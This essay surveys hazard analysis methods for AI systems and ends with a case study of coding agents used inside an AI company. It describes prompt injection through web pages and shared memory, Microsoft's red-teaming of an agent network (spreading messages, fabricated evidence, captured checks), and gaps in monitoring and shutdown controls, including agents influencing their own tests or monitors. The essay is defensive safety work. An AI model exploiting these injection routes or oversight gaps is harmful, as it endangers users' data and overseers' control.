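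Sulaman and colleagues got a more modest result for the car's collision avoidance system. Their FMEA identified 21 hazards, and an earlier STPA of the same system had identified 22. They counted 13 hazards found by both methods, 8 only by FMEA and 9 only by STPA. On this evidence, a team that used STPA alone would have missed 8 of the 30 hazards.

The counts depend on how broadly each hazard is defined. Two STPA hazards each matched two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared hazards on the FMEA list correspond to only 11 on the STPA list. That leaves 11 STPA hazards that FMEA did not find. A longer list may just divide the same problems more finely, so the number of hazards is a poor measure of a method.

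STPA's standard questions led to more detailed explanations of causes, especially delayed or missing signals between components. Neither method found a hazard involving human error, perhaps because the driver had only a small part in the system.

The study covers only one small system. Its STPA results came from earlier work by the same lead author, and knowing them could have influenced the results from the other method. The system was also already in use, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either method performs on a system that is only planned.

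A better test would give the same published plan to several teams with equal experience and time. Some teams would use STPA and others FMEA or open discussion, without seeing each other's results. Assessors who didn't know which method produced each list would then judge whether the hazards were real and important. Neither Sulaman and colleagues nor Fleming and Leveson had a comparable team use another method without seeing the first team's results.

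*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a trial at Google that gives some evidence of how much work the analysis takes. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google judged that an analysis done at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, and the trial was about keeping a service running rather than about AI.

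### First uses on AI systems

In 2024, Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three kinds of AI system: one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and one that turns text into images for artists. They found that STPA's four steps also worked for these systems, but that analysts needed extra guidance because some models are much harder to understand than others. They published this guidance as PHASE.

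Much of their information came from people who knew the systems. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image tools, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. But the sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published paper and one meeting with the developers, which is closer to what someone working from a plan would have.

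*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applies the four steps to an AI agent that helps researchers inside an AI company and has access to secret code. Other researchers had already published a sketch of a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this arrangement. The analysis lists six losses and 18 hazards but, as a demonstration, follows only one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company.

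One control action in the analysis is shutting the agent down. The responsible team could fail to shut it down after a leak, shut it down when no leak had occurred, act too late, or keep it off long after dealing with the problem. The analysis then looks at why the team might act too late. The company may be in a hurry to finish its research, and the security staff may not have the authority to overrule the research managers. Testing the model would not reveal either cause, and better monitoring would not remove them.

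Another unsafe control action is a memory reset that doesn't fully work. A software bug could cause this, but the analysis also shows that no feedback confirms the memory is empty afterwards. The operators in the earlier example who restart misbehaving copies lack this confirmation too.

The demonstration produced human, organisational, operational and technical causes from a published description. The paper concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The cautious "may" is appropriate because gaps were fairly easy to find in the safety case, which was only a sketch that its creators had not meant to be exhaustive. No second team looked for gaps without STPA, and the paper acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same ones.

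Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) examined how an advanced AI could weaken each part of a simple control loop. Their paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, provides a table of prompts that analysts can use in the fourth step, when they look for loss scenarios. For example, the AI may work much faster than the person in charge or know far more about the task. The organisation may depend on it so heavily that nobody wants to stop it, or the rules for its use may not have kept up with its abilities.

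At the hospital, the prompt about speed would lead an analyst to ask how many nurses the agent can move before a manager has read the first message. Barrett and colleagues expect control actions with the wrong timing or duration to be especially difficult problems, because people and AI systems work at such different speeds.

Their table covers only a person controlling a system that contains AI, during normal operation. It leaves out groups of agents, AI systems that modify themselves, and AI systems that control other things. It would help analyse the manager's control over the rota agent, but not thousands of copies that influence each other through a shared memory. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with others, and they note that no hazard analysis method can guarantee a complete list. Carlucci and colleagues have since used STPA alongside two other methods in their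 study of coding agents.

A more basic objection is that drawing control loops makes little sense for an AI so capable that nobody could control it. Barrett and colleagues reply that designers could still learn from the exercise that their planned system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. They could learn this only if they left the loop visibly incomplete instead of filling it with a control they merely hope to have later.

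## Guided brainstorming and hazard lists written by AI

STPA prompts analysts with four ways a command can be unsafe. Other methods use their own prompts and don't require a diagram of control loops. They need only a description of what the planned system should do and a few people who know the work.

### Guide words and what-if questions

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is widely used in the process industries. The team writes down what each part of the system should do, then combines that intention with each of a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", to describe possible deviations. For each deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards already exist.

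Suppose a chain of pharmacies plans an AI assistant that answers customers' messages. One of its functions is to pass urgent questions to the pharmacist on duty. Three guide words give these results:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | An urgent question never reaches the pharmacist | The customer describes a dangerous reaction as "a bit of a rash" | The customer keeps taking the medicine |
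| More | The assistant passes on far more questions than intended | It treats every mention of pain as urgent | The pharmacist starts skimming and misses a serious case |
| Late | The question arrives too late to help | It comes in at night and waits until the shop opens | The customer takes another dose before anyone replies |

A designer could easily overlook the second row, because passing on too many questions looks like caution. The second row also limits how far the designer can fix the first, because an assistant that misses fewer urgent questions will probably pass on more harmless ones.

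In the structured what-if technique, a facilitator asks the team what happens if each step of the process goes differently, using broad prompts such as timing and amount. At the pharmacy, the facilitator might ask what happens if a customer sends a photograph instead of text, or if two pharmacists each think the other has replied. The team doesn't work through every combination of guide word and function, which saves time but makes the result depend more on the facilitator's skill. The evidence on what analysts miss includes a trial comparing this technique with failure mode and effects analysis.

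Ziosi and colleagues warn that engineers developed such methods for bounded, predictable systems, and that they can be hard to apply to general-purpose AI. The pharmacy can list its assistant's functions on a page, but nobody could list every function of an agent that will attempt almost any task a customer gives it. The team would have to choose a few typical tasks and accept that the analysis leaves out the rest.

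### Hazards that don't follow from any function

Some hazards have nothing to do with a function failing, so even a complete list of functions can miss them. In 2008 the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, the German air traffic control company DFS and the Future Aviation Safety Team published a method for finding such hazards. Analysts can derive many hazards by asking, for each function, what happens if information is missing or misleading and whether anyone would notice. The method's developers call the remaining hazards "functionally unimaginable". For example, air traffic controllers may come to rely too heavily on an alarm because it works well. A lost pilot may also cross a runway without intending to, and analysts who haven't listed "keep lost pilots off the runway" as a function won't ask what happens when it fails.

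The pharmacy could have a hazard like this even if the assistant works as designed. Customers may discover that the word "urgent" gets a faster reply and start adding it to every message.

In this method, people who do the work brainstorm to find such hazards. In aviation, these are a controller and a pilot who had no part in designing the new operation and are willing to play devil's advocate. They are joined by a moderator, a note-taker and perhaps an expert on the design, making a group of four to six people at most. The project leader does not attend. Participants name as many hazards as they can, and nobody may criticise or analyse them during the session. HAZOP meetings usually cover risks and solutions as well, which the method's developers think disrupts the search and causes some hazards to be missed.

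The moderator prepares a private list of hazards before the session. If the group gets stuck, the moderator points to a neglected part of the operation without naming a specific hazard. Afterwards, the moderator compares the group's hazards with the list. The experts should have found most of the listed hazards without help, as well as a good number that the moderator had not thought of. If every hazard they found fits the moderator's prepared categories, the moderator probably steered too much.

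Analysts examine the functions only after the brainstorm, especially if the same experts take part in both. They then use the Future Aviation Safety Team's catalogue, which had about 220 areas of change by 2008, for further prompts. The developers drew diagrams of how the three sets of hazards overlap but published no counts, so it isn't known how much each stage adds. The boundary between the two kinds of hazard also changes as the list of functions grows. Once somebody adds keeping lost pilots off the runway to the list, analysts can derive the hazard from it.

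### Language models as generators of hazards

A language model can list hazards quickly, which is useful when the aim is to collect as many as possible. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that writes about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin intend it to produce first drafts for experts, and they had few industrial worksheets to compare its output with.

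AHA!, a 2023 tool for designers of AI products, takes a description of a planned use of AI and generates examples of how it could harm different groups of people. Farsight, from 2024, works while a developer is writing the prompt for a prototype. It retrieves reports of past incidents related to the prompt. It also generates possible uses, affected people and harms, all of which the developer can edit.

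*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that focuses on choosing relevant past incidents. The user enters a product's name, description, technologies and purposes. A language model, GPT-4o, then categorizes the product on eight features, such as its technology, its field of use and the people it serves. The tool ranks past incidents by how many of these categories they share with the product and how similar their descriptions are to the product's. For each of the top five, it shows a scenario, ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggested safeguards. The full collection has 2,034 incidents.

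Tang and colleagues compared the ranking with one based only on the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o judged which of two incidents was more relevant to the product, and chose the one from RiskLens in 212 of 246 pairs (86 per cent). The result held for products from the following twenty months. But GPT-4o had also produced the relevance scores used to train the ranking, so RiskLens may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them, which is reassuring, though the check was small.

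Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience to plan a risk assessment before and after using the tool. The participants rated their second plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. The study had no control group, and nobody else rated the plans. People who spent another hour on the task without the tool might also have preferred their second attempt.

HaGen works in the opposite direction, from an outcome back to its causes. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) bases it on reports that pilots, controllers and others voluntarily send to NASA. The analyst enters an outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and can add conditions such as clear skies. HaGen returns a set of contributing factors, a story that connects them, a plausibility score and links to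 the most similar real reports.

The researchers tested it with three small language models on ten outcomes. In the configuration they chose as best, 13 per cent of the scenarios were invalid, for instance because they had the wrong outcome. The sets of factors were about as close to real reports as those from older search algorithms, which can't write the story. A second version takes the factors from one of those algorithms and uses the language model only to write the story, which removes the invalid sets.

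### How often the models are wrong

Resemblance to expert work is a poor test of quality. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same diagram of a process plant. All the resulting worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. At that rate, an expert would have to find and discard between 126 and 162 scenarios from a worksheet of 200. The models were not new when the study appeared, and newer ones may do better.

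*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, up to GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from the car industry. In each case, a car produces unrequested drive force, and the model has to describe the hazard and rate the risk. An AI judge scored the descriptions from 0 to 1, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers. Most models scored above 0.9 for identifying who was in danger, but none scored above 0.2 for the chain of causes. The models often left out circumstances such as a slippery road or poor visibility.

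Part of this may be unfair to the models, because in one published example the experts' description has the car going downhill, while the scenario printed beside it doesn't mention a slope. But the models' risk ratings were also poor. The best score was 0.261 out of 1, with every risk class counting equally, compared with 0.171 for a few simple rules that used no AI. Models had particular trouble judging whether a driver could still avoid the accident.

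Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering made the most dangerous kind of error more common. The share of cases that the models classed as needing no special safety measures, although experts thought they did, rose from 15 to 41 per cent. The benchmark covers only one malfunction, but on this evidence a developer might use a model to suggest hazards and should not let it decide which to drop.

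Other errors come from the way people build the tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists references to safety standards that don't exist or don't apply, requirements too vague to test ("the system should be safe"), and missing records of which prompt produced which result. To avoid relying on the model to be thorough, the paper's own STPA tool creates four empty slots for every control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This guarantees that the model addresses every question, as guide words do for a human team, but not that its answers are right.

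### The competence shadow

Experts find it harder to notice a hazard missing from an AI's list than one that is wrong. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reading the list first makes people less likely to notice what is missing. His example is a robot that helps elderly people at home. The AI's list might focus on mechanical faults and collisions, and an engineer who starts from it may never consider how someone with dementia would react to the robot's warnings.

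Siddique describes four ways this happens. The AI's categories limit what reviewers can easily think of. Reviewers spend most of their time checking entries instead of searching for new ones. They doubt a hazard they found themselves if the AI didn't list it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the analysis.

His model turns each effect into a fraction and multiplies them. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and the AI finds 65 per cent. The reviewer can add only to the 35 per cent that the AI missed, and the four effects reduce the reviewer's ability to 0.8, then 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 of what remains. Together they find

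0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68,

or 68 per cent, which is less than the analyst would have found alone. Siddique compares this with three other ways of working:

| Way of working | Share of hazards found |
|---|---:|
| One analyst, no AI | 85% |
| The AI writes a list and one person reviews it | 68% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
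| Analysts find the hazards and the AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| One analyst writes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these fractions as plausible values, not from measurements of safety engineers, and calls for experiments to measure them. The 0.3 matters most and is probably too low. It assumes that someone who spends 30 per cent of the time searching finds only 30 per cent as many hazards, but people usually find the easiest ones first.

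The comparison also gives the reviewer in the second row 40 per cent less time than the analysts in the other rows. On Siddique's assumption that ability falls in proportion to time, an equally rushed analyst would find 51 per cent alone and about 67 per cent with the AI looking for gaps afterwards. Reviewing the AI's list would then be as good as any other option for one person. If everyone has the full time, the reviewer reaches only 70 per cent, and writing one's own list is again better. The order of work therefore matters mainly if managers do not cut the time allowed.

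An AI that found enough hazards by itself would also remove the problem. Siddique gives 74 per cent as the threshold at which a reviewed AI list matches the lone analyst, but his formula gives 84 per cent.

The best evidence he cites comes from another field. In an experiment with 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. This makes the shadow plausible but doesn't show how large it is in hazard analysis. Still, writing one's own list before opening the AI's takes little effort, and it resembles the aviation moderator's rule of not showing experts the hazards prepared in advance.

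### Planned systems have no incidents to retrieve

Given the company's plan for web-reading agents that share a memory, RiskLens might return one incident in which a web page misled an agent and another in which stored data leaked. The analyst would have to work out how the two problems could combine.

The tool's features make this harder. The original eight describe the product as a whole, and none records who can write to a memory or which components share data. After the user study, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including whether a harm spreads or stays contained. That feature had a weight of 0.006 in the new ranking, the lowest of all 21, but it could be the most important one for a shared memory.

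HaGen's plausibility score more directly favours hazards whose contributing factors have occurred together before. The score is a sum of fractions, one each for single factors, pairs, threes and so on. Each fraction is the share of combinations of that size that have previously occurred with the outcome. Suppose the factors are icing and a breakdown in communication, and the outcome is an emergency landing. If past reports connect each factor with such a landing, but never both together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1 out of a possible 2. The hazard loses half the possible points because the pair is new, even though both factors are familiar.

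The structured part of a scenario can only include factors from NASA's categories. Mascia and colleagues use "novel" to mean a new combination of known factors, not an unknown kind of failure. They also measured realism by similarity to past reports, so a correct warning about something new would have lowered the tool's measured realism.

Past incidents can still prompt useful questions about a plan. Tang and colleagues suggest asking which circumstances made a failure possible and whether the new product shares them. If a safeguard rules the failure out, the analyst learns that the company must keep that safeguard.

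## Hazards that arise only when components are combined

The European aviation method is based on the premise that future hazards are most likely to be found where planned changes interact. Masson and Morier do not present this as a finding, but there is a practical reason to accept it. The team that builds a component usually looks for hazards in it, but often nobody is assigned to examine two teams' components together.

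An interaction hazard has a simple formal definition. Let H(S) be the set of hazards in a system S, and let S + A be the same system with component A added. A hazard h is an interaction hazard of A and B if

h ∉ H(S), h ∉ H(S + A) and h ∉ H(S + B), but h ∈ H(S + A + B).

A hazard arises only from combining two components if today's system doesn't have it, adding either component alone doesn't create it, and adding both does. For three components, the hazard must be absent from today's system, remain absent when any one or two of them are added, and be present when all three are.

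The result depends on what S already contains. Suppose one team at the company tests web reading on today's product and another tests the shared memory on the same product. Both teams correctly conclude that an outsider can't plant lasting instructions. If the company then releases the two features together, outsiders will be able to plant them, a hazard that neither team could have seen. If it releases the memory first and the web team repeats its checks on the new product, the same hazard will seem to come from web reading alone.

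### Web reading, shared memory and authority to act

The next example adds a third component to the company's plan. A is web reading, B is the memory shared by all copies of the agent, and C is the authority to act without asking, for example by sending messages or paying invoices. The table covers all eight combinations.

| Components | What an instruction planted on a web page can do |
|---|---|
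| None, B, C, or B and C | Nothing, because no copy reads the page |
| A | Mislead one copy for one session |
| A and C | Make one copy take a harmful action in one session |
| A and B | Mislead every copy that looks up the entry, for as long as it stays in the memory |
| A, B and C | Make copies throughout the organisation take harmful actions |

With A and B, the copies may all give bad advice, but a person can still notice before following it. If the copies also have the authority to act, people no longer have that chance.

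The number of components a hazard requires depends on how the analyst words it. "An outsider can trigger a harmful action" requires only A and C, while "an outsider can trigger harmful actions throughout the organisation" requires all three. An analyst who leaves out the scale will record the smaller hazard and may think the analysis is complete.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so an attacker can use the untrusted content to tell the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on many products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. The vendors usually responded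 by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, but they can't do this for users who create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different sources.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. An email assistant could follow the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by asking its user before it writes to a stranger. Meta warns that such designs can still fail, for example if the user approves a message without reading it.

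A shared memory creates a gap in this rule, because the rule applies to one session at a time. On Monday, a copy without access to any documents reads a web page and writes a note. On Tuesday, a copy that can open documents and send messages reads the note. If the company trusts its own memory, neither session has all three properties, but an attack planted in the web page still works. The company would have to distrust every entry whose contents it couldn't trace to a trusted source. Meta suggests similar filtering by author for agents that write code inside a company.

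### A proof that safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is unsafe. He models capabilities using a *directed hypergraph*, in which an arrow can start from several capabilities at once, whereas an arrow in an ordinary graph starts from only one. The arrow represents a rule that takes effect only when all the capabilities it starts from are present.

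To find out what a system can do, the analyst starts with its capabilities, applies every rule whose preconditions are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is called the *closure*, and a system is safe if its closure contains nothing from a list of forbidden outcomes.

Three rules are enough to describe the company's agents:

1. Web reading lets a planted instruction reach one copy.
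2. An instruction in one copy, together with the shared memory, reaches every copy.
3. An instruction in every copy, together with authority to act, causes harm across the organisation.

If the company has web reading and the memory, the first round adds an instruction in one copy, the second adds an instruction in every copy, and then the process stops. If the copies also have authority to act, a third round adds the harm. Without the memory, the process stops after one round. No rule has more than two preconditions, but the harm needs all three components, so an analyst who examined only pairs of components would miss it.

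Spera's proof uses the smallest possible example. There are two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden outcome f, and one rule by which u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The closures are

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each of the two capabilities is safe alone, but together they reach f. This couldn't happen if every rule had a single precondition, because anything the two reached together would then be reachable by one of them alone. A company that approves components one by one therefore has no guarantee that the finished product is safe, however careful each approval is.

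An analyst can record which combinations are unsafe by listing only the *minimal unsafe sets*, which are unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed. A combination is unsafe exactly when it contains one of these sets. For the company's agents, the minimal unsafe set is web reading, shared memory and authority to act. This method works because, in Spera's model, adding a capability can never make a system safer. Real components often do make a system safer, such as a person who reviews memory entries. To include the reviewer in the model, the analyst would have to list "nobody reviews the entries" as a capability.

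Spera also looked for joint dependencies of this kind in 900 records of tasks that involve several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found at least one in 42.6 per cent of the records. The share was 47.4 per cent in the first benchmark and 36.5 per cent in the second. These figures don't measure how common hazards are, because a joint dependency can be harmless. In Spera's example, a travel agent can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. The figures suggest that a model limited to single preconditions would misdescribe many real tasks. An automatic procedure identified the dependencies in the first benchmark, and one team processed both benchmarks, so Spera plans to repeat the count on two others.

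The main limitation is that somebody must already know the rules. For the company, the hard part is realising that a copy can pass a planted instruction into the memory. Anyone who has written that rule down could probably work out the rest without a computer. The method would be more useful for a product with hundreds of rules, where nobody could follow every chain by hand.

The mathematics is also less new than the title suggests. Spera acknowledges that logicians described the same effect in the 1970s and that security researchers have long studied attackers who combine harmless permissions. At least one of his additional theorems, that a new capability adds less the more a system already has, is wrong. In his smallest example, the capability u₁ adds one item to an empty system but two to a system that already has u₂. The main proof doesn't depend on this theorem. Spera works for a company,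 Minerva CQ, and the paper lists a provisional patent on the method.

### Reducing the number of combinations

Twelve planned changes can be combined into 66 pairs and 220 triples. Aviation's catalogue of areas of change has varied in length, but with 120 entries it would give 7,140 pairs and 280,840 triples. At ten minutes per combination, a team could examine the 66 pairs in 11 hours, but the 280,840 triples would take more than twenty years of full-time work.

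Analysts can start by discarding combinations that cannot occur. An agent with no network connection, for example, can't read live web pages. With twelve possible changes, ruling out one pair also rules out the ten triples that contain it. But the combination must be impossible, not just unlikely or against company policy. An engineer might mistakenly let web-reading copies write to the memory, even if the company intends never to allow it.

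The analyst next narrows the list of combinations by tracing shared resources and flows of information. Two components can usually interact only if something connects them, so the analyst writes down what each one reads, changes and relies on. Suppose five of the twelve changes use the shared memory, four rely on the same on-call operators and three open customers' documents. Then at most 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 pairs share a resource. For triples, the analyst traces the information further, from a web page to a copy of the AI, from that copy to the memory, and from the memory to a copy that can act.

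Some connections are easy to miss. Two agents built on the same model may exchange no data and still make the same mistake at the same time. Two new kinds of alarm may each be manageable, but together leave an operator too busy to answer either. Besides data, the list of resources should therefore include models, suppliers, people's attention, and habits that change slowly, such as how carefully reviewers read.

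Analysts can also start from a loss and work backwards. A stranger can obtain a customer's documents through an agent only if the stranger can influence the agent, the agent can access the documents, and there is a way to send them out. If three of the twelve changes provide a way in, two provide access and four provide a way out, there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 triples to examine instead of 220. This method finds only combinations that lead to losses the analyst has already listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends working both forwards from the system's features and backwards from possible harms.

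One method adapts techniques from nuclear power and aerospace, and includes a step called *aspect interaction analysis*. An *aspect* is a capability of the AI system, a field it knows about, something that lets it affect its surroundings, or an area of life where harm could occur. The analyst asks whether each pair of aspects could together enable a new risk, amplify an existing one, or change its nature.

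At the invented company, web reading and the shared memory together let an outsider plant lasting instructions. The memory and the large number of copies make ordinary mistakes worse, because one wrong note about tax rates could spoil thousands of invoices. This second case doesn't strictly count as an interaction hazard, since a single copy could get an invoice wrong. It may still be the more expensive problem, so the analyst should keep it, and can make it fit the definition by including a number in the hazard, such as "more than a hundred customers receive wrong invoices".

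Some hazards can arise only when three or more aspects of a system are combined. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to computers, which could plan attacks that would not be possible with only two of the three. They advise against checking every such combination and suggest using lists of known and imagined threats instead. This keeps the work manageable, but it helps least with new combinations from which nobody has yet imagined a threat.

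### How many factors does a failure need?

Research on software gives some hope that checking small combinations is enough. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, a microwave oven controller that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes needs two conditions to fail.

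One study analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97 per cent of the 109 faults that were described in enough detail to judge. Another 233 recalls lacked that detail. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures. No failure in the data needed more than six conditions to trigger it.

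NIST, the American standards agency, calls this pattern the *interaction rule* in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. Testers apply it with *covering arrays*, sets of tests that include every combination of input values up to a chosen number of inputs. A program with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ possible settings. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs, because each test covers 4,845 groups of four inputs.

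An analyst of a planned AI system can't save nearly as much work in this way. A program may crash during a test on a combination that the tester never thought about, but an analyst with only a scenario on paper has to recognize the hazard without a crash to reveal it. Although one scenario with all twelve changes contains all 220 triples, somebody still has to notice the dangerous one.

The numbers may not apply here either, because they describe conditions inside a program, whereas an AI company's components include people, rules and other companies' products. Kuhn and colleagues caution that their approach may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events, and that it works best when each input has few possible values. An agent may take a sequence of hundreds of steps, and its input is ordinary language, which has very many possible values.

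The data also leave out failures that nobody found or could explain, which may be more complicated. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* reports that bugs with indirect causes, which are generally harder to reproduce, involve more factors. Slides from NASA (2012) raise the possibility that as developers remove simple faults, the remaining ones need more conditions to occur. If so, a mature product could pass every pairwise test and still have serious faults.

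I would still examine all the pairs when there are only 66, and then the triples suggested by shared resources or losses. The analyst should report the remaining combinations as unexamined, because the software figures don't justify calling them safe.

### Evidence from networks of agents

Combinations of communicating AI agents are especially important because each agent may belong to a different person or company. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes among multi-agent risks those that are absent when agents operate individually, which matches the definition of an interaction hazard. Its examples include agents that jointly get around limits on each of them, and one agent's error passing through a chain of others. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly argues that a system can behave unsafely even if every component complies with its rules.

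These are mostly arguments about what could happen. In December 2025, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* said research on such risks was only beginning. Some of the most direct evidence since then comes from Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026). The researchers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a person, had spent weeks posting in forums, exchanging private messages and trading.

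They found four problems that arose from interaction:

- **Spreading.** A single malicious message reached all six agents in a test group. Each agent disclosed private data and passed the message on. It circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.
- **Amplification.** A false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence.
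- **Captured checks.** Agents that tried to confirm a false claim asked other agents that the attacker secretly controlled. Checking therefore made them more likely to disclose information.
- **Hidden origin.** An attacker obtained private data through an agent in the middle, so the agent that disclosed the data had no sign of who wanted it.

The third result is a deliberate version of the pesticide example, in which one company's agent confirmed a false claim by asking another's.

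These are case studies, so they don't show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. The agents also ran on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class variants, and newer models may resist better. Microsoft Research says that nobody could reproduce the attacks by testing agents in isolation. This is true of the spreading, which needs several agents. But a tester could reveal the weakness in a single agent by sending it a request that appears to come from another agent and seeing whether it gives away private data. An analysis of the network would show how far the damage could go.

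Interaction also helped the defence. A few agents began warning others about suspicious messages without being told to, and one wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post. Other agents later repeated the statement's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. An analyst should therefore also ask which protections a planned connection might create, and whether removing the connection would remove them.

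Microsoft Research recommends, among other measures, limiting how many times agents can pass a message on. That would slow an attack that has to pass from agent to agent, but it would do very little to protect the company with the shared memory, where every copy can read a planted entry directly.

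## A complete example: coding agents used inside an AI company

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied three hazard analysis methods to the coding agents that an AI company uses on its own software. They wanted to know whether methods from other industries would reveal risks that tests of the model miss. They used STECA to look for missing control loops in published plans, STPA to look for unsafe control actions, and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for hazards that build up through ordinary work while every component works as intended.

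Companies often use a model internally well before they release it, and they may never release some models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. An agent that can change the company's code may also be able to change the software that monitors it or trains its successor.

### The company and its safeguards

The company in the study is a composite of several developers, reconstructed from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and existing laws. It limits access to model weights and other sensitive resources. AI monitors read the agents' sessions, a second automated stage filters and summarises what they flag, and people examine a small share of the cases. People also review code before it joins the shared codebase, and usually have to approve any command that isn't on a permitted list. At least some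 agents work in sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. Staff can report worrying behaviour, and an incident team investigates.

Published figures are available for some of these safeguards. OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, and people saw flagged cases after about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week.

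Assuming these safeguards makes the study more informative, because any hazard the team still finds persists despite them. Real companies sometimes fall short of the composite, though. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) outlines Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

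The team listed six losses: leaked proprietary information, breaches of the company's ethical standards or safety policies, damage to its reputation, lost revenue, violations of regulations, and loss of human control over its code and infrastructure. They concentrated on the leaks and the loss of control, which they define as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

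All six are losses to the company, so a stolen model counts as lost property, even though people outside the company might suffer most from what the thieves do with it. The team set this limit because an analysis that also covered society would have been too broad to produce usable requirements.

They then identified eight hazards that could lead to these losses:

1. An agent has more permissions than its task requires.
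2. The agent's work enters the codebase without an effective independent check.
3. Automated filters alone decide which monitoring data people see.
4. The safeguards don't match the model's real capabilities or autonomy.
5. An agent receives a task beyond those the company has validated it for.
6. Agents act faster than the people overseeing them can detect a problem and intervene.
7. The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
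8. The company can't safely undo changes or shut the agent down because other systems depend on it.

The composite company's design brings it close to the third hazard, because two automated stages choose nearly everything its human auditors see. It could reduce the problem by also giving the auditors a random sample of unfiltered sessions.

### Gaps in the public record

The team first wrote a concept of operations for the composite company, then used it to build a table of 21 control relationships. Where the sources neither stated nor implied an entry, such as who acts or what feedback they receive, the team wrote "absent" instead of guessing. They assumed only practices so common that nobody would bother to mention them. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies this way.

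The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring, access control and code review. Most of the gaps in these areas concern quantities, such as whether a 30-minute delay is short enough for fast-moving agents, or whether reviewers can keep up with the number of changes. The documents contain much less about who sets the policies and who coordinates the safeguards.

Four control actions have no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the agents may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model the company no longer trusts, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires both the risk assessment and the incident reports. A company has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, which leaves little time to work out who should report it.

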